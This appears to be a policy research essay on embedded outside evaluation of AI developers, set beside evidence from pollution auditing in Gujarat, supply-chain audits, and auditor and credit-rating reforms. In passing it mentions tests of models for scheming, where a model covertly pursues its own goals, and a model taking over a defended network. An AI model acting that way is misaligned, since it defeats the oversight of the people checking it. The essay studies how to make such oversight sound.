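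A rule like this is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and because people speak more freely if a casual remark will not appear in a report. But following it also reveals to the company what the evaluator has heard. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo has to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI could then refuse, or offer a carefully worded statement that the system had "reduced coverage during maintenance". If it refused and the logs were unavailable, readers would learn that Apollo's conclusions had limits but might not learn about the shutdown.

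OpenAI also controls whom Apollo may talk to. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious obstacle for an employee with a concern about the company itself. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise something in private.

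Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Nobody had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Reading internal messages could serve some of the same purpose, because evaluators would come across tests and worries they hadn't known to ask about.

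In response to the criticism, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, chosen because they mattered most for current safety claims. OpenAI may have chosen well, and six weeks with the right records could be more useful than months of unrestricted browsing. But the developer decided which records were the right ones, and an evaluator with broader access could have checked that decision.

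### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, between Altman's pledge and the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals are relevant to embedded evaluation because they partly concerned the researchers' dealings with outside groups. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

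Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny misconduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They say they did not leak a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, and do not believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. By their account, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident.

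This is their own account, and it isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. But even if the three did break a rule, employees who believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired will plausibly tell evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. Clear rules would also better protect the company's secrets, since employees would know what not to share.

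They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four assessors. On access, Korbak wrote after the November announcement that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Transluce supports the factual part of his complaint, as it also says that it lacks employee-like access.

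*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he had reason to see the case that way. Still, the three researchers' letter illustrates his point about where complaints can go. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and Transluce would have to take a dispute over redactions to the same committee.

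### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

More than 100 people signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets out five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Neither developer's published terms clearly meet all five.

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** editorial control, disclosed conflicts, no ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no company money. Accenture is a commercial partner. | Transluce is unpaid and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
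| **Several viewpoints:** multiple groups across the main areas of risk, free to publish disagreements | METR, SecureBio and Accenture. METR has published a disagreement. | Four groups, all working on alignment and safeguards. No reports yet. |
| **Transparency:** open terms and direct contact with the board, with redactions limited in time and to a few critical interests | METR can disclose redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence. | Transluce can report refusals and contact a board committee. It can publish nothing on internal-only models, and its terms give no date when redactions end. |
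| **Protection from retaliation:** safeguards against lawsuits and secure funding | METR's donors protect its income. | Transluce's terms provide a route for complaints, but mention no protection from lawsuits. |
| **Access equal to that of privileged employees:** the same systems and spaces, and candid private talks with staff | Announced for METR, which saw sensitive data and interviewed staff. | Transluce says its access is not comparable. Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to staff who aren't on a list. |

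Anthropic comes closer on access, but OpenAI's evaluators have disclosed more about their terms in advance. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because its pilots had barely begun when METR had already finished an assessment at Anthropic. The pilots' final reports could show more or less access than the critics expect.

Both developers most clearly fail to meet the condition on redactions. The signatories would accept redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time. "Non-public information" covers far more than that, because almost everything inside a company is non-public. A time limit would also suit this kind of evidence. Competitors may value details of a training method in November but have little use for them two years later, when researchers could still use them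 to check whether METR had been right.

The letter calls for candid conversations with staff and for protection of evaluators from retaliation, but not for the same protection for staff who talk to them. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that staff may need it more than evaluators do.

The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the operating conditions of outside evaluations, as an example of how developers and evaluators could state these conditions in standard terms. They name Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. That will make its terms easier to compare with those of other evaluations, but a standard description doesn't mean OpenAI met the conditions. In November, an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet. No standard was binding, but the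 Forum had published conditions two months earlier that OpenAI could have adopted.

### Ties other than money

An evaluator who takes no money can still have a stake in the result. The field is small, and people move between organizations. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also lists joint work with OpenAI, including stress tests of OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to test, and finding them inadequate could reflect on its earlier work.

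The charge that evaluators have ideological ties is harder to assess. METR and Apollo specialise in the danger that people lose control of AI, and so do many of the developers' own safety researchers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls public outside assessments "urgently needed". Three leaders of Transluce and employees of METR and SecureBio signed the Forum's letter, which urges every leading developer to embed evaluators. Doing so would give groups like theirs more work and influence. None of this is hidden or improper, but people who have devoted their careers to a danger may be too quick to see it.

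Such a bias would usually push evaluators towards alarm, while sponsorship would usually push them towards reassurance, but the two cannot be relied on to cancel out. Evaluators might overestimate how dangerous AI is and also how carefully a developer handles it, because they regard its safety staff as allies. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against a simple version of the charge, because according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The Forum's condition about differing viewpoints is the natural remedy, since a team that doubted the danger would look for different mistakes in the evidence.

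Working inside a company could also change evaluators who arrive with no ties to it. An evaluator who sits near the engineers for four months learns which tests they privately consider weak, which warnings they usually ignore and what has worried them recently, much of which is never written down. She also learns that they are tired and well-meaning, and that they had reasons for their shortcuts. Korbak and colleagues describe close communication with outside investigators as essential to building trust. That trust makes staff more candid, but it may also make an evaluator reluctant to criticize them harshly.

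None of the sources on these agreements measures whether evaluators become more sympathetic to the company they work inside, so this remains a plausible risk. OpenAI's limits on contact might reduce it, but they also limit what evaluators learn, and an evaluator who meets only approved employees may hear mostly from people who think the company is doing a good job. Anthropic's broader access for METR seems the better choice if something else limits the sympathy, such as a second team that never works on site.

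Evaluators could also test whether working inside a company makes them sympathetic to it. Each member of an embedded team could write down, before arriving and again at the end, how likely they think it is that the company's safety claims are true. A second team would read the same documents but never meet the staff. If the embedded team repeatedly ended up more lenient, the reason could be sympathy, or the staff could have told them something true and reassuring. Both teams would therefore have to record which facts had changed their minds.

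## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators who test AI models before release mostly work at the developer's invitation, even when they refuse its money. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when factories can no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors.

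### When factories hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory in the category the experiment studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

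The court had set rules to keep the auditors honest. Teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Audit prices also suggested that at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost around 40,000.

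To check the accuracy of the auditors' reports, the researchers sent other teams to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The limit for particulate matter (fine solids and droplets in smoke) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the second teams found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the second teams found 59%.

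Most of this gap must have come from the auditors. Part of it could have arisen because factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the second team was, so some may have run more cleanly on the day of the audit. But factories also knew the audit date under the reformed system, where the gap was much smaller.

### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

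- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

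The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a fund that the factories pay into. The engineering colleges were a good choice for the repeat checks because the rules barred them from auditing factories of this class, which meant they had no reason to please a future client.

The pay formula took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's reading for each pollutant, divided it by the usual spread of readings, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. As the researchers describe the formula, a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset one that was too low for another. It therefore penalised auditors who consistently made factories look clean more than careless auditors whose errors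 went in both directions.

### More truthful reports from the same firms

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. They did not tell the factories' auditors in advance or pass the results to the regulator.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
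| Excess of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 56% of the repeat readings. The new rules cut this 29-point gap by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still reporting far too many factories as just below the particulate limit.

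The improvement does not seem to depend on which audit firms joined the new scheme. More honest firms might have been keener to join, which would have produced the same improvement without changing any firm's behaviour. But some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets of rules and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, compared with 15 points across all firms.

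This comparison has two weaknesses. A firm could employ several teams, and may have sent its better people to the factories where someone would check their work. The within-firm result is also less certain when the researchers use the repeat measurements to correct for each factory's true pollution. Auditors' readings were then 0.15 standard deviations higher under the new rules, with a p-value of 0.12. Still, differences in honesty between firms can't easily explain the whole pattern. Choosing AI evaluators for their integrity may help less than changing the terms on which they work.

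### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. To isolate the effect of the new rules, they left out factories in a parallel experiment with more frequent inspections by the regulator. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could easily be due to chance.

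The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest, and many still broke the law afterwards. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, though they had reason to believe those readings because the same factories had long records of violations.

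The dirtiest factories risked the harshest penalties if their audit reports were accurate. The Board could order a utility to cut off a factory's electricity, and a tenth of the factories that submitted audits had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment. The Board responded with a closure warning or disconnection over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

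*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That sounds more general than the original paper's result, because the paper's evidence for air is weak.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing harm from pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and are far from definitive.

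### Which change mattered?

The experiment tested all the changes together because there were too few factories to test each change separately. It therefore shows that the package worked, but not whether random assignment or central payment would work alone.

The bonus for accuracy began a year later than the other new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Under the new rules, reported pollution had been falling from season to season, probably because factories were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

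The repeat checks may also have improved accuracy by themselves. Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, where they had no particular reason to expect a check. Perhaps they realised that someone might check there too.

The higher fee alone is unlikely to have made audits much more accurate. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but taking all the measurements properly cost about 26,000 more than taking none. A firm that cared only about money would have kept the extra pay and continued to invent readings, unless it expected to be caught.

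Duflo and colleagues argue that each change helps the others work. If the factory still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business, even with some risk of a check. If somebody else chooses but nobody checks, the factory can bribe the auditor. If the fee is too low to cover the work, even an independent auditor will skip some of it. This seems right, but it is an argument about incentives, not a result of the experiment.

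### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the Board needed the High Court's permission and did not introduce them until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the factory nor an official can pick one. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit.

The announcement in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* had promised that someone would double-check auditors' work. In 2019, however, 3ie reported that officials were still only reading the audit reports and had not sent anyone back to the factories to repeat the measurements. A former official said the Board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

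So Gujarat adopted a different package from the one the researchers tested, and it left out the part that would have shown whether the rest worked. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a figure for false reports after 2015.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found problems. Its *Other important issues* (2022) lists missing data on total emissions, readings that did not match those of the Board's inspectors or automatic monitors, and reports that the public could not see. The CAG concluded that the purpose of the scheme "is defeated". These findings are hard to interpret because the CAG does not say whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high, and its sample also included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized factories.

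The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model and decided against it. They had no corps of auditors, and factories could have challenged the new rules in court.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for environmental audits throughout India. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but an earlier rule allows them to work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. The rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave who pays, and how much, to later guidelines. If companies can choose and pay their auditors for some audits, those audits will have the conflict of interest that the experiment removed.

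The national scheme has been slow to start. The government chose an agency to run it in March 2026, and the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* said application forms for auditors would be "available soon". Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, accurate reports led factories to clean up because the regulator could punish the worst polluters. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close a factory or collect compensation.

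Some of the same researchers have since tested ways to rely less on auditors' visits. In the Gujarati city of Surat, factories installed devices that continuously send readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories to a market in pollution permits, and J-PAL reports that those factories emitted 20% to 30% less than the rest. Because the comparison factories had the devices too, this is evidence for the market, not the devices. But it shows that a regulator can sometimes replace an auditor's judgment with daily measurements, regardless of who pays.

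### Factory audits in global supply chains

Companies such as clothing brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions, and send private auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) summarises the researchers' study of nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less training or experience, and when they were all men.

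The result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, but nobody assigned the payers at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better working conditions, for example because they want a good report to show to several buyers. Fewer violations on a return visit could also mean that the supplier had fixed the problems found the first time. A count of reported violations can't show which reports were wrong, because nobody knows the true number, whereas the Gujarat experiment had repeat measurements to check the reports against.

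The findings on training and repeat visits are still useful because they concern problems that changing who pays the auditor would not fix. An inexperienced team may miss violations even if it isn't trying to please anyone. The result on repeat visits also weakly supports the concern that embedded evaluators grow sympathetic to a developer's staff.

### An equivalent experiment with AI evaluators

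To run the Gujarat experiment with AI models, an organisation separate from the developers would keep a list of qualified evaluators. For half of the evaluations, the organisation would choose an evaluator at random and pay it from a common fund, and the developer would have to give that evaluator access. For the other half, the developer would choose an evaluator on its usual terms. A second team would then repeat a random sample of the tests from both halves.

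Choosing evaluators at random would mean little unless there were several qualified ones for each kind of danger. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few groups can test a leading model for, say, help with biological weapons. With so few groups, the organisers could have each one work under both sets of terms, as some of the Gujarat firms did. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's business. That would suit evaluators who have to learn a developer's internal systems, though the supply-chain results are a reason not to keep the same team indefinitely.

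A common fund would also solve less of the problem than it did in Gujarat, because even an evaluator that takes no company money, such as METR, depends on the developer for access. The organisers would have to set the terms of access and publication as well.

The second team would have the hardest job. Two competent teams can get very different scores from the same AI model because they differ in elicitation, whereas two competent people who sample the same wastewater should get nearly the same reading. If both teams use the same weak prompts, they will agree and both be wrong. The second team should therefore rerun some tests exactly as the first team did, to check the reporting, and put more effort into other tests to see what the first team missed.

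A bonus for agreeing with the second team could do harm, because evaluators would learn to use whatever methods they expected that team to use. It would be better to penalise an evaluator for reporting that a model lacks an ability which the second team then demonstrates. If the second team gets the model to take over a defended network, that proves the model can do it, whereas another failure would add little evidence. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the first team tested, and the second team should not depend on that developer for future work.

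Another difficulty is that the experiment would need many evaluations. Suppose evaluators on the usual terms wrongly clear a model in 29% of tests, and the new terms cut this to 5%, about the size of the change in Gujarat. The experiment would need about 40 tests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the new terms only cut wrong clearances from 29% to 17%, it would need about 200 in each group. The real numbers would be higher, because these figures assume that the tests are independent, and tests of the same model are not. Even the smaller experiment would need several times as many tests as METR's 15 evaluation reports. To run enough tests, several developers would have to take part for years, or the organisers would have to assign each model's cyber, biological and other tests to the two groups separately.

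The repeat checks could start sooner. Once a model is public, a second team can choose a random fifth of the tests in an evaluator's report and repeat those that don't need special access. This would give evaluators reason to expect someone to check their work, but it would not show whether it matters who chooses the evaluator.

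## Company auditors and credit raters: rotation, bans on other business, and inspection

The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. In accounting and credit rating, the company under review mostly still chooses and pays its reviewer, and regulators have tried to limit the harm with other rules meant to keep reviewers independent. Some of these rules are decades old and cover thousands of companies, so researchers have had plenty of evidence to study, but rarely from randomised experiments.

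An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors need both opinions, but few want to pay for work that other investors can use free. The company has a better reason to pay, because a trusted opinion makes it cheaper to raise money, and the law requires listed companies to have an audit. Rating agencies used to sell ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings.

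### Enron and the mortgage ratings

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services, so Andersen would have put both incomes at risk by being strict. Some of Enron's senior finance staff had previously worked at Andersen.

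Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and limited the partner who leads an audit to five years in a row. It made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. It also created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audit firms.

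The rating agencies' great failure came a few years later, when they gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities built from US home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The banks that packaged the loans chose which agency to hire and could take their business elsewhere. Moody's employees testified to Congress that after the company went public in 2000, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share. This conflict of interest was one cause of the failure, and another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

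The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, still defends having issuers pay for ratings, noting that even among mortgage securities, the lower-rated ones defaulted more often over ten years. This defence is fairly weak because ratings can be in the right order and all be too high. If 10% of AAA securities default and 40% of securities rated several grades lower default, the order is correct, but an investor who bought AAA securities expecting almost no defaults has still lost money.

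### Selling other services to an audited company

An auditor who also sells consulting to a client has more to lose from a disagreement over the accounts. When Congress acted, researchers already disagreed about whether this makes audits worse. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor also manipulated their reported earnings more. In the same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no sign that fees for such services made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, so neither comparison can establish what a ban would do.

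The bans are hard to evaluate because they arrived together with other reforms. The US ban came in the same law as partner rotation and inspection. The European Union's 2014 reform combined limits on other services with compulsory changes of audit firm, according to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* (Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia-Lacalle, 2024). The argument for a ban therefore rests more on incentives than on measured results. A similar ban on AI evaluators would apply to Accenture, which is both an evaluator at Anthropic and a commercial partner of the company.

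### Changing the partner

Rotation is meant to end relationships before they become too friendly, and to bring in someone who may notice what the last person missed. But the newcomer knows less about the client.

The US rule requires only the lead partner to change, so the audit firm can stay. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the rule's effects in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from the PCAOB, which approves the topics of such research but does not review the conclusions. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), the data covered 2,385 mandatory partner changes at 3,300 clients of the six largest firms between 2008 and 2014.

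Audit quality did not decline as partners approached the five-year limit. In the first two years after a change of partner, companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts, which suggests that new partners find some old mistakes. But the accounts for those two years were no less likely to contain errors. One reason may be that audit firms have the new partner shadow the old one before the change. This protects against blunders, but plausibly also passes on the old partner's opinion of the client.

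Robert Whited and three colleagues reached a similar result from public documents. They searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 cases in which a company said it had changed audit partner because of the five-year rule. Audits didn't improve afterwards. The researchers found some evidence that serious errors became more likely in the first year or so, but they urge caution about this finding because such errors are rare and the sample was small.

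These studies don't show that long relationships are harmless. All the partners were subject to the five-year limit, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved after more than five years with the same client.

A similar rule in China seems to have done more good. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) examined 273 listed companies and found better audits in the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces where the law was less developed and no small group of audit firms dominated the market. Rotation made no difference where legal institutions were stronger, perhaps because lawsuits and regulators already kept audit quality high.

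### Changing the whole firm

A new audit firm has to start almost from the beginning, without the files and colleagues that a new partner at the old firm would inherit. Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year for a fee 16% below normal, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later more than recovered the discount by charging higher fees. The quality of the audited earnings was still lower in the first three years than afterwards, so the extra hours apparently didn't make up for what the new firm had yet to learn. An older Italian study, described in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, found that the stock market regulator cautioned audit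 firms most often in their first year with a company.

Another finding from Italy suggests that the prospect of reappointment also affects audit quality. Bocconi University's *Mandatory audit firm rotation* summarises research that found audits were best in a firm's final term, when the client could no longer reappoint it. The hope of another term may make auditors lenient, but a firm also knows its client best by the final term, which could explain the result without any bias. A single long, non-renewable term would make sense under either explanation, and a similar arrangement could work for AI evaluators who hope to be invited back.

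Results elsewhere conflict. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites one study in which only changing the partner improved audits in Italy, and another in which only changing the firm affected what auditors disclosed in South Africa. The EU's 2014 rules require listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). The limit rises to 20 years if they invite other firms to bid, or 24 if two firms share the audit.

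### Joining a client, or coming back to one

Auditors, like AI evaluators, may hope for a job with the company they judge. The one-year wait in Sarbanes-Oxley makes such a move less convenient and stops auditors from negotiating over the accounts with colleagues they left a few weeks earlier. It doesn't remove the incentive, since a good job may be worth waiting a year for.

A related Chinese rule requires an audit partner who has rotated off a client to wait two years before auditing it again. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that clients were more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just forced larger corrections to their accounts, and that returning partners tended to treat them more favourably. A friendly relationship can evidently survive a two-year cooling-off period.

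*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators to protect developers' secrets. A wait long enough for those secrets to become outdated might also reduce evaluators' temptation to please a future employer.

### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, US audit firms reviewed one another's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced this peer review with its own inspections (*Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose some of a firm's finished audits and judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The firm can contest a draft of the report before the board publishes it. A serious finding means that the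 auditor had not done enough to support its opinion, but the client's accounts may still be correct.

All US auditors of listed companies became subject to inspection, so a comparison group has to come from foreign auditors. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect any auditor whose clients have registered with the US market regulator, but some governments did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Clients dislike such warnings, so their greater frequency suggests that these auditors had become less eager to please.

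Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, but two findings support a causal effect. The groups did not differ observably before inspections began, and the effect appeared in countries both with and without their own audit regulator.

Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors have no mandate to check. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. These companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement due to the threat of inspection. The repeat checks in Gujarat may have had a similar effect.

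Investors responded to the published reports. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, compared companies' finances before and after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies. Those companies raised additional outside money worth 1.4% of assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. An earlier summary by MIT Sloan, based on 35 countries between 2002 and 2014, reported these effects as 0.5% and 0.3%, so their size is less certain than their direction.

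Publishing the inspection report was essential to this. According to MIT Sloan, investors did not seem to notice better accounts until the report came out, typically more than two years later. A careful AI evaluator would have the same difficulty getting its work noticed if an inspector reported only to the developer or to a government office.

### A sudden fall in deficiencies

An inspector can come under pressure too. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so audit firms can't punish it by withholding money. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, appoints the board and approves its budget. In 2026 the SEC removed four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, according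 to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

That August the board published remarkably good inspection results for the four largest audit firms. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, gives the figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The share of examined audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2022 and 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

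With 64 audits examined at each firm, chance is very unlikely to explain the lower rate. The firms may have improved, since their results had already been getting better, but the earlier trend would have given a rate of about 14% to 17%. Kramer suspects that the new board, or the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed. His evidence is indirect: the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date, and firms may have been contesting findings in the meantime. He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. The rate could also have fallen because the inspectors changed which audits they picked.

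Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the drafts secret. If the PCAOB published how many findings it dropped between draft and final report, readers could at least see whether that number jumped.

Regulators may also remove other parts of the post-Enron system. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC wants to exempt most listed companies from having an auditor test their financial safeguards, and managers have long considered this testing too expensive, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). The SEC's chief accountant denies that the agency plans to weaken the rules on auditors' independence, according to Ho's *SEC Chief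 Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*.

### When S&P began to charge issuers

Clients have paid their auditors for so long that it is hard to compare this arrangement with one in which someone else pays. Credit ratings offer a better test, because for four years one big agency charged bond issuers while the other charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

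| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Ratings of the same bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher on average |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference |

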